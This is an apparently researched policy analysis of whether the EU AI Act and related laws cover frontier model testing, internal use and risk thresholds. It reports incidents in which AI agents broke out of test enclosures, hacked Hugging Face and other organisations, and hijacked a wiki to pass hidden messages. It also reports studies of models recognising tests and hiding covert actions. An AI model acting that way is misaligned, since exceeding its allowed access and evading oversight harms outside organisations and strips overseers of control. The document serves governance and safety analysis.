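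Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. Based on the model's documentation, without experiments, they judge that ESM3 could make four of these steps easier, including design and weaponisation. They also cite researchers who think that today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real danger, and they acknowledge that an attacker would still need materials and a laboratory. Their evidence is enough to justify a proper risk assessment, but not to predict its result. The Act, as the Commission interprets it, does not require anyone to carry out this assessment.

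Under the Act, only a general-purpose model can be classified as having systemic risk. ESM3 can do many things with proteins, but the Act leaves open whether versatility within a single field counts as "significant generality". One recital supports including ESM3, since it treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general. The Commission's guidelines support excluding it. They use human language as a criterion, on the grounds that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and they list models of physical systems as an example of what is not covered. Designating ESM3 as a model with systemic risk wouldn't avoid the question, because only general-purpose models can be designated. Yet Annex XIII includes "biological sequences" among the inputs and outputs to consider, which suggests that legislators had biological risks in mind.

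Qureshi and colleagues would like the Commission to interpret "general-purpose" more broadly, designate ESM3, and widen the language requirement in its guidelines, none of which needs legislation. They also suggest amending the Act so that the Commission can designate a dangerous model even if it is not general-purpose, and adding biological models to the EU's export controls.

The paper seems to understate the problem. It gives the training computation for the smallest version, the downloadable one, as 1.07 × 10²⁴, which is above the Commission's 10²³ threshold. But 6 × 1.4 billion parameters × 771 billion tokens is only about 6.5 × 10²¹, so the published figure probably belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version. If so, the smallest version fails the Commission's test on computation as well as language. Dropping the language requirement would bring in the largest version, which already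 has filters, but still leave out the one people can run on their own machines.

### Other ways to draw the line

The most direct alternative is to test what a model can do. One study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining scores on several general benchmarks into a single measure. It uses principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. This would identify a capable distilled model that a measure of computation would miss. But the method depends on tests such as HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and these tests stop distinguishing between leading models once all of those models solve nearly every problem. ESM3 would also score zero because it can't process the questions.

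Tests for dangerous capabilities would be more informative than training computation, but they cost more, they can't be run until the model exists, and a model may deliberately underperform on them. There would be a strong case for replacing the computation threshold with capability tests if models trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations regularly matched those above that level on dangerous tasks, and if separate teams testing the same model got similar results.

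The number of users is another possible criterion. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) proposes it for the AI Act, and the Digital Services Act already uses it for platforms. It suits harms that grow with every user, such as T4's lower marks for applicants who write in a minority dialect. It is a bad guide to weapons risks, where one user may be enough. It is also hard to apply to open-weight models, because the developer can't count the people running copies. Incident reports could show how much the number of users should matter. If most serious cases come from ordinary use of popular models, and few from rare misuse of very capable ones, it should matter more than it does now.

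Legislators could also regulate companies instead of models, by covering everything a developer builds once its revenue or research spending passes a certain level. California's revenue test does this in part. A company couldn't escape such a rule by switching to distillation or by using more computation when the model runs, and duties such as security and internal governance concern the whole company anyway. But the rule would miss a small firm that built a dangerous model cheaply. It makes sense if dangerous abilities stay concentrated in a few rich companies, but much less if small firms can match those companies within months.

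Computation still has one advantage over all of these, because a developer can calculate it before training begins, so it is a good trigger for telling a regulator that a large model is coming. Capabilities and reach could then count for more in deciding whether the full duties apply. The Act already permits much of this, because the Commission can add benchmarks, accept rebuttals and designate smaller general-purpose models. In February 2026, however, the Commission was giving the criteria for doing so a low priority.

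## Whether the duties reach testing and internal use before release

A developer can work out before training starts that its model will cross the EU's threshold, but the AI Act is much less clear about whether the developer must manage the model's risks before releasing it. The question became urgent in the summer of 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organisations' systems during security tests.

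### The incidents

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It had cut them off from the internet, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see their full ability. The models reached the internet anyway and, from 10 July, broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

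The outcome of the legal dispute depends largely on which models did this. A research model that OpenAI used only internally carried out most of the intrusion. OpenAI (2026) said in an update to its first announcement that it had never intended to release that model. GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's flagship, played a smaller part, repeating one step of the attack and copying private test data into a public data set.

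There had been warning signs before the break-in. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was, and testing resumed. Hugging Face itself detected the break-in and reported it to law enforcement. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 20 July OpenAI linked the attack to its models, and it said so publicly the next day.

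Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, recounts that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Anthropic counted four such incidents in its September assessment. It said that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but that a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's models were therefore never properly enclosed, unlike OpenAI's, which escaped from an enclosure.

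### Whether OpenAI notified the Commission

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* states that OpenAI did report the attack to the Commission's AI Office, and Bastians and Herbosch agree, so it almost certainly did. Benifei's complaint may still be accurate for Parliament, since companies send incident reports to the AI Office, not to legislators.

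The date of the notification is less certain. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a reposted article of unclear origin, cites a Commission official as saying that both companies informed the Commission before the incidents became public. If so, OpenAI must have done this shortly before its own announcement, because it had identified its models as the attackers only a day earlier.

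The record on OpenAI's other incidents is less consistent. Euractiv reports that the company did not file a report on its agents' activity in May on RubyGems, an online software registry. OpenAI said that the agents had done harmless tasks there and that it could not confirm claims of attempted attacks. Its agents also took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages. Euractiv says OpenAI did not report this, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says a Commission spokesperson confirmed that it had.

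A company can notify the AI Office without conceding that the Act applies. One that has signed the Code of Practice might well report a doubtful case as a precaution.

### The argument that the Act exempts testing

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act if they happen before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. The European Commission repeats the exemption in its FAQ. A company can therefore train a model, find it useless and discard it without writing anything for a regulator.

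The definitions support the same conclusion. Article 55 binds only providers, who by definition place a model on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model excludes research models and prototypes. Zhang Ying argues in the Huxiu article *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) that these provisions together create a structural gap, because legislators had a finished product in mind.

Two specialists apply this reading to the Hugging Face attack. Küsters, of the think tank CEP, concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the reporting duty because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. Küsters calls the gap structural because companies run their most demanding tests before release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, according to Bot Mutiny's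 *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting.

The exemption is based on the assumption that a model does not harm outsiders while it stays in the laboratory. The incidents show that this assumption can be wrong, but they do not change the text. Scannell thinks the drafters never imagined agents escaping during a test.

### The argument that the duties begin earlier

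Article 55(1)(b) covers risks from a model's "development", and recital 114 refers to the model's entire lifecycle. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) notes that the Commission considers the lifecycle to begin at the large pre-training run. The duty to notify the Commission of a large model also arises before release.

The most natural reading of Articles 55 and 2(8) together seems to be that a provider must answer for a model's whole development once it puts the model on the market. This gives the word "development" in Article 55 a real meaning, while Article 2(8) still protects a model that the company abandons before release. The AI Office can then examine past conduct, though it may have little power to intervene while a test is going wrong.

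A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory, and that the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute similarly told MLex (2026) that the Act should not be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

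The more persuasive argument for this view is that a model attacking somebody else's servers is no longer being tested. Supporters can also point out that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but an escape does not fit the Act's meaning of that phrase. The Act uses it for planned, temporary trials of an AI system outside the laboratory, in which the provider gathers data and checks that the system meets the rules.

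Even if the exemption ends when the model escapes, Article 55 applies only to the provider of a marketed model. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business. OpenAI did not supply its research model to Hugging Face in any ordinary sense. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service, and this is the weakest point in the Commission's position. The comparison with a virus supports having a rule about escapes but doesn't show that the Act contains one.

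### A released model under test

The argument that the duties cover testing and internal use is strongest when the model is already on the market. Article 2(8) exempts activity before release, so it does not obviously exempt a test that a company runs afterwards. The provider also already has duties under Article 55 for that model, including assessing risks from further development.

GPT-5.6 Sol fits this description. OpenAI could argue that the version it tested with reduced safeguards was a different model from the one it sold. That argument would be hard to make, because the Commission treats a provider's later changes to a model as part of the same lifecycle. The Code also calls for companies to test versions with few safeguards as part of the assessment, and it would be odd if the duties that require this testing didn't cover it.

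The AI Office could therefore examine how OpenAI contained Sol without deciding whether the duties cover unreleased models. But Sol played a limited part in the attack, so a case about Sol alone would leave out most of what happened. Bastians and Herbosch consider the Hugging Face incident reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. The obvious example would be an otherwise identical attack involving only unreleased models.

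### A successor awaiting release

Companies test their next models for months before selling them. During OpenAI's tests, an internal model from the same family as the forthcoming Astra created an administrator's credential using material that earlier agents had left behind, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Suppose that T4, a model from the fictional developer Tarnfield, escapes during an outside evaluator's test in August 2027, two months before its release, and enters a hospital's network. On a strict reading of Article 2(8), Tarnfield has no duty to the AI Office under Article 55 at that point. When it releases T4, it must show that it has assessed and reduced the risks, and it could hardly omit the escape from its model report.

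But if Tarnfield is alarmed enough to cancel the release, T4 never reaches the market and the duty to explain may never arise. The AI Office would then have the least right to information about the models that most alarm their developers. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the risk appears when the technology becomes available, whether or not the public can use it. He thinks the Act needs updating if the exemption is that broad.

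### A model kept for internal use

Some models will never be sold, and a company may instead keep them to write code, produce training data or run experiments. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies automated AI research as one of the most consequential of these uses. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) also connects the question of whether the duties cover internal use to AI systems that could create new versions of themselves, and warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house.

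Under Recital 97, the duties on models should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and if people's rights are not affected. The law firm Weil infers that the duties do apply if either condition fails. The Commission has adopted much the same view. Its examples of placing a model on the market, as listed by Freshfields, include some internal use.

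The Act would not cover an unreleased model that Tarnfield uses only to draft office memos. It would probably cover one that screens customers' requests to T4, because Tarnfield relies on that model to provide a service. It is unclear whether the Act would cover a model that writes code for T4's successor, because the model contributes to a future product but Tarnfield's engineers might have managed without it.

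The duties are harder to apply to OpenAI's research model on this basis. The company was testing it, and there is no sign that any product depended on it. The attack on Hugging Face may have affected people's rights, but the recital seems to be meant more for ordinary use of a model, such as ranking a company's own employees, than for an accident during a test. The Commission told MLex that internal use, including this kind of testing, "might constitute market placement", and that it would assess each incident separately.

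*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from Apollo Research, sets out four ways to bring internal use within the Act, all based on the parts of Article 2 that define its scope. These are harder to apply to general-purpose models because the Act treats models and systems differently. A company "puts into service" an AI system when it first uses the system itself in the EU for its intended purpose, so internal use can count. The Act has no equivalent for a model on its own. The rule about foreign companies whose output is used in the EU also mentions only systems. An agent with tools and instructions is arguably a system, but Article 55 applies to the model inside it.

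Pistillo also examines Article 2(6), which exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A developer might invoke it for a model used only to do AI research, but would find it hard to prove that the purpose was solely scientific if the results went into commercial products.

Article 2(8) is also unclear about models that a company never intends to release, because the period "before" release could either last for the model's whole life or never begin. Apollo Research prefers to end the exemption when a model is first deployed, internally or externally, though it acknowledges some doubt about general-purpose models. That would sensibly separate testing a model from using it, but OpenAI's research model would still have been exempt until it escaped.

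### What the Code and American laws add

The Code of Practice is clearer than the Act about the period before release. Its commitments, including the light tests and the rule against continuing when a risk is unacceptable, apply while a model is in development.

The Code cannot extend the Act, however. If Article 2(8) exempts an unreleased model, a signatory that neglects these measures has broken only a voluntary promise. The model report is also due only at release, so a company would not ordinarily write one for a model it does not release.

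California's SB 53 expressly requires large developers to address internal use in their frameworks and in regular summaries to the state. New York will require the same from January 2027. Huxiu reports that Illinois lists development among the activities that trigger its law, though the main disclosure duties in the American state laws still depend on deployment.

The Hugging Face attack exposed weaknesses in both California's and the EU's rules. California's SB 53 applies to a developer from the start of training, but it doesn't cover an incident that did so little harm. The EU's Code covers this kind of breach, but the Act may not cover the model responsible.

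A bill in the US Congress would have the same problem as the EU rules. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would require reports of certain grave events, including loss of control, but only if they occurred outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the bill's draft is dated three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The sponsors cited the attack in support of the bill, but the bill's reporting rule might not have covered it.

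### How well duties on models suit agents

An agent can affect the real world during testing if it finds a connection to it, so testing is harder to separate from use than it was for chatbots. *Regulating AI Agents*, by Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, argues that the AI Act relies on assumptions that are harder to maintain for agents: that a developer can define a model's boundaries at deployment, that the model's risks stay fairly stable, and that each human participant has a distinct role.

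An AI system that does well in one setting can do badly in another. For example, Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine in the company's office. The first version lost money, but a later version, with better models and a second agent supervising, did much better there. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it gave away a games console.

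Duties on models are still useful for agents. Many agents are not high-risk systems, so the duties on the underlying model may be the most demanding that apply. A model's ability to plan and use tools comes largely from its training, which only the developer controls. Gardhouse and colleagues also find that the Code requires extensive measures against misuse, which the Act itself covers only lightly.

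The duties fit less well where the danger comes from many agents and their surroundings. OpenAI had assigned its agents separate tasks, but they shared discoveries and divided up the work. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed during the attack were among those 198. An evaluator who tested one agent at a time, on tasks it could finish, might have missed this behavior entirely. Article 55 covers the sources of a risk, so it is broad enough to require tests of groups of agents and the computer systems around them. But a provider that assesses the model in isolation will miss much of the risk.

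Continuous oversight is difficult too. Küsters notes that OpenAI's first usable warning came from an infrastructure failure, even though some agents had written in their reasoning that they might be exceeding their authority. Finding such a passage afterwards is much easier than picking it out from millions of others in time to act.

### What would settle the matter

Guidance from the Commission would be the quickest way to clarify the duties. The Commission could state that tests of a marketed model are covered, say when internal use counts as placing a model on the market, and explain what a company must do if an unreleased model escapes. Lagodinsky has asked for such a clarification and told MLex that deciding case by case is "not enough for legal certainty". Küsters suggests using guidance, the Code or a separate mechanism to set out how to report incidents from pre-release tests. His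 example is aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

Guidance would not bind the courts, and it can't add a duty that the Act lacks. The Court of Justice could give a final answer if the AI Office penalised a company and the company challenged the decision. In a case about GPT-5.6 Sol, the judges could rule for the Commission simply because the model was already on the market. They would have to decide whether an escape, or internal use, is enough to trigger the duties only if the case concerned a model like OpenAI's research prototype.

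The Commission is still gathering facts. According to Uuk, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents had occurred and where the EU was affected. The second question is directly relevant to the Commission's theory that an effect on the EU market makes the Act enforceable.

Amending the Act would be the surest remedy, because the main obstacle is in its text. Legislators could keep Article 2(8) for most research but require developers of models above the computation threshold to contain them securely, and to report serious incidents, from the start of the main training run. Developers already have to notify the Commission of such models before release, so the AI Office would know whom to ask. The burden on research would be modest compared with requiring a complete model report for every prototype, and a company could no longer avoid the reporting duty by deciding never to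 release the model.

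## Whether the risks can be measured, and who decides what is acceptable

A developer eventually has to decide whether the remaining risk is small enough, and the EU Code, California and New York all let the developer set that limit. This makes sense only if developers can estimate the risk reasonably well and the public is content to let them choose how much danger other people should bear.

### Two ways to state a limit

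A developer can define its limit as a capability or as a probability of harm. Tarnfield uses a capability for cyber offence, where tier 3 begins when a model can break into 25 of Tarnfield's 50 simulated networks by itself. To set a probability limit, Tarnfield might decide, for example, that T4 must not raise the yearly probability of an attack that cuts off water to 100,000 people by more than 1 in 1,000.

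Testers can check a capability limit within days by running the model on the networks. But the figure of 25 depends on a guess about how much harm such a model would do, and nobody has to write that guess down. If water companies improved their defences, the same model would become less dangerous but stay in tier 3.

A probability limit concerns the harm itself, so people can compare the risk with other dangers, such as floods, and add up several risks from one model. But nobody can observe a chance of one in 1,000 a year, so somebody has to estimate it.

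*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies use estimates of harm to set their capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding about a particular model. This is sensible as long as the estimates are accurate enough to put the thresholds in roughly the right place.

### A worked estimate

Suppose Tarnfield wants to know how much extra harm T4 would do each year by helping unskilled criminals attack water companies. It multiplies four inputs:

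extra harm per year = attempts × chance of success × added help × harm per success

"Added help" is the proportion by which T4 raises the chance of success. If criminals succeed 1 percent of the time without T4 and 1.5 percent of the time with it, the added help is 50 percent. All the figures here are invented.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 20 | 100 | 500 |
| Chance of success without T4 | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |
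| Added help from T4 | 10% | 50% | 250% |
| Harm per successful attack | €4 million | €20 million | €100 million |
| **Extra harm per year** | **€16,000** | **€10 million** | **€6.25 billion** |

The high figure in each range is 25 times the low one, which doesn't look absurd for any single range, but the highest answer is about 390,000 times the lowest.

Tarnfield is unlikely to be wrong in the same direction about all four inputs. Suppose each range has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value, the errors are independent, and being five times too high is as likely as being five times too low. The 90 percent range for the answer then runs from €400,000 to €250 million, so the top is still 625 times the bottom.

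The middle of that range is €10 million, but a few very bad possibilities pull the average up to about €68 million. T4 would therefore meet a limit of €50 million a year if judged by the middle estimate, but not if judged by the average. Anyone who sets a numerical limit also has to say which of the two it applies to.

Even a vague estimate can settle some cases. On the same assumptions, there is only about a 1 percent chance that the true figure exceeds €1 billion. But assuming independence probably understates the risk from T4. If the model were very helpful, more criminals would try, so attempts and added help would rise together. Tarnfield's tests also mainly measure the added help, and it depends on police, insurers and the water companies for the other inputs.

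### What a clean test record proves

Testing a safeguard many times gives firmer numbers, but less reassurance than people often expect. Suppose T4's filter blocks 300 forbidden requests out of 300. If the filter's failure rate is *p*, the chance that it blocks *n* requests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 tests without a failure, Tarnfield can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the filter fails less than 1 percent of the time. If users sent a million forbidden requests a year, as many as 10,000 could get through. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, Tarnfield would need about three million tests without a failure.

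The same calculation applies to capabilities. If T4 fails in 50 separate attempts to break into a network, its true success rate could still be about 6 percent. At that rate, a criminal who could make 100 attempts would almost certainly get in.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Tarnfield learns little more from three hundred rewordings of one request than from a single test. The formula also assumes that testers notice every failure, which is hard when nobody can read all the records. After its models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the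 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The company found no other case as serious, but that result depends on Claude having recognised any such case in the transcripts it read.

A safeguard can also pass every test and then not be running when the model is used, which testing the safeguard itself would not reveal. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports on one such gap, which lasted from May 2025 to April 2026.

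### Models that recognise tests

Tests are even less informative if a model can tell that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 sources, came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Today's models are much more capable, so they can probably do better.

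Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, found that it does. The researchers trained OpenAI's model o3 not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from users, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also reasoned more often that it was in a test, and when the researchers removed that idea from its reasoning, covert actions became more common. The training may well have helped, but probably by less than the drop to 0.4 percent suggests.

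Running more tests doesn't solve this problem. Suppose T4 misbehaves in 2 percent of the tasks it takes to be real and never in a test it recognises. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.2 percent of tests. After 3,000 tests, they would have seen about six cases and would be confident in an estimate that is ten times too low.

The UK AI Security Institute faced this difficulty in October 2026, when it replayed a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. The newer models may be safer, better at recognising the test, or both.

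A model can also mistake reality for a test. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models discounted evidence that what they took to be a simulation was real. A model that behaves recklessly whenever it believes nothing is at stake could therefore cause real damage.

To address the problem of models recognising tests, evaluators can build tests from real tasks, check a model's reasoning for signs of suspicion, or suppress the internal activity associated with recognising a test. When Anthropic suppressed this activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. None of these methods shows how a model would behave if it were certain that it was not being observed.

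### How companies set limits now

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, specified the capability at which they would pause development, or had a systematic way of looking for unknown risks. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52 percent.

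These scores are based on documents, so a company gets no credit for measures it hasn't written down. The criteria also favour numerical limits, so someone who thinks such limits are premature would score the same frameworks higher. But a framework that doesn't say when the company would stop is weak by almost any standard.

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, reached a similar view of companies' practice in its review of the EU Code. It cited the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for abilities linked to large-scale dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. CSET considered the Code much more rigorous than companies' existing practice, partly because companies must set their risk tiers in advance and can't adjust them to suit a particular release.

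The Code still leaves the hardest step to the company. *Global AI Governance Overview* finds the same weakness in AI regulation generally, because the rules it examines describe the structure of a risk assessment in detail but give too little help with carrying one out. The study covers only documents, so it can't show how much trouble this causes in practice. The worked estimate suggests it could cause a great deal, since two careful companies could follow every instruction and one could still reach an answer hundreds of times higher than the other's.

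### METR's reviews of Anthropic's misalignment rating

Anthropic has published more of its reasoning about risk than most developers, and has let METR, a non-profit evaluator, criticise it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers, among other things, the danger that its models are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. The argument is a chain of claims whose likelihood Anthropic rates in words. For example, it considers severe, hidden misalignment throughout a model "very unlikely", and its safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. Overall, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February.

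People can use words like these together and mean very different odds. In 1951 Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, asked colleagues what odds they had in mind when they jointly wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. A reader of the *Risk Report* can't tell whether "low" means one chance in 100 or one in 100,000.

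Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the rating on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing.

They thought the risk was indeed probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

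A rating that depends on models having limited capabilities will become outdated as they improve, and evaluators may struggle to notice when that happens. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities because it did not yet have hard enough tasks. METR still thought the model was unlikely to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on earlier trends and on information from Anthropic. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

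METR had already accepted a conclusion of Anthropic's without accepting its evidence before the October review. Anthropic's February report rated the risk from automated research as very low, partly based on a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed that report, criticised the survey's small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the rating only because of later evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

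### The measurement of research acceleration

Anthropic's safety policy also contains a numerical threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company reaches it when it observes or expects its models to be improving twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause rather than, for instance, more computing power. The threshold matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to test each model and improve the safeguards.

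In its public report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than double. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and said it was plausible that it had exceeded that figure. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators.

METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results:

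- Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- Including models from all developers brought the figure down to 1.4.
- AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, though METR was very unsure of this.

Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. But much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

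Outsiders can't check most of this. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, since spreading a method that accelerates research would be dangerous, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement. Outsiders' conclusions also depend on which models they can see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of public models alone could fit a single jump followed by ordinary progress. The scores of unreleased models make steady acceleration look more likely.

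METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, a METR employee who did not work on the assessment, thought Anthropic had crossed it. The company had written in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current models.

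The threshold of two lies inside METR's range, so nobody could tell from the data alone whether Anthropic had crossed it. The company could settle this only because its policy counts expected acceleration as well as observed acceleration. Still, writing the limit as a number made the dispute easier to follow. METR could say that 1.97 was close to two, but it had no such way to contest the word "low".

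### Who should set the limit

Supporters of self-written frameworks argue that developers know their models best and can correct a misplaced threshold faster than any regulator.

This knowledge helps Tarnfield estimate the risk, but not decide how much risk a water company's customers should bear. Tarnfield also earns more if the limit is lenient. Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons between its February and August reports. Such changes may reflect better science, but when a company writes the thresholds it must meet, outsiders have trouble telling whether it changed them for that reason or for its own convenience. The EU Code requires companies to fix their tiers before a release, which prevents last-minute changes but doesn't stop a company from choosing lenient tiers from the start.

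Regulators answer to elected governments, so they have a better claim to decide for people who never agreed to the risk. They can also hold every competitor to the same limit. Teichmann argues that, under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, deciding how much bias or loss of privacy to accept requires political and ethical judgement as well as technical analysis.

The usual objection to a numerical limit is that a regulator couldn't check it. METR had unusual access for eleven weeks and still got answers between 1.1 and 2.9 on a much simpler question than the probability of a disaster. A company facing a strict limit could also choose convenient inputs. If Tarnfield halved three of the inputs in the worked estimate, the result would fall to an eighth of its original value, and each change would look defensible. But a regulator could challenge each input and ask for evidence, which is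 harder to do with a single word.

Supporters of official limits often cite aviation, where regulators require that each type of catastrophic system failure happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators based this figure on accident records, in which airliners had roughly one serious accident per million hours. Faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures, so they allowed each a hundredth of that rate.

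Demonstrating this by testing would take three billion flight hours, so engineers instead measure how often the parts fail and combine the results. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. AI developers have neither the accident records nor the independent parts. The same trick might get past both of T4's filters, and the next model may fail in ways that T4 never did.

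Nuclear power is a closer comparison because severe accidents were too rare to count when regulators began estimating their probability. The first large American study, in 1975, combined the failure rates of parts such as valves and pumps. In January 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said it no longer considered the study's overall risk estimate reliable, and two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. The commission kept using the method because it showed which weaknesses mattered most. In 1986 it set a public goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death.

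Regulators can therefore choose a limit before they can measure the risk precisely, and engineering data could not have determined the 0.1 percent figure. But the nuclear estimates at least started from measured failure rates for valves and pumps. A limit for AI in the same form would currently state what the public will accept, but companies could not yet prove that they met it.

British safety law offers an approach that depends less on numbers. A company must reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Teichmann interprets the AI Act's high-risk rules this way. Applied to T4, this standard would let a regulator ask why Tarnfield left out a safeguard that its rivals use, without first agreeing on the probability of an attack. The standard would not be enough by itself, because a model could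 have every reasonably practicable safeguard and still be too dangerous to release.

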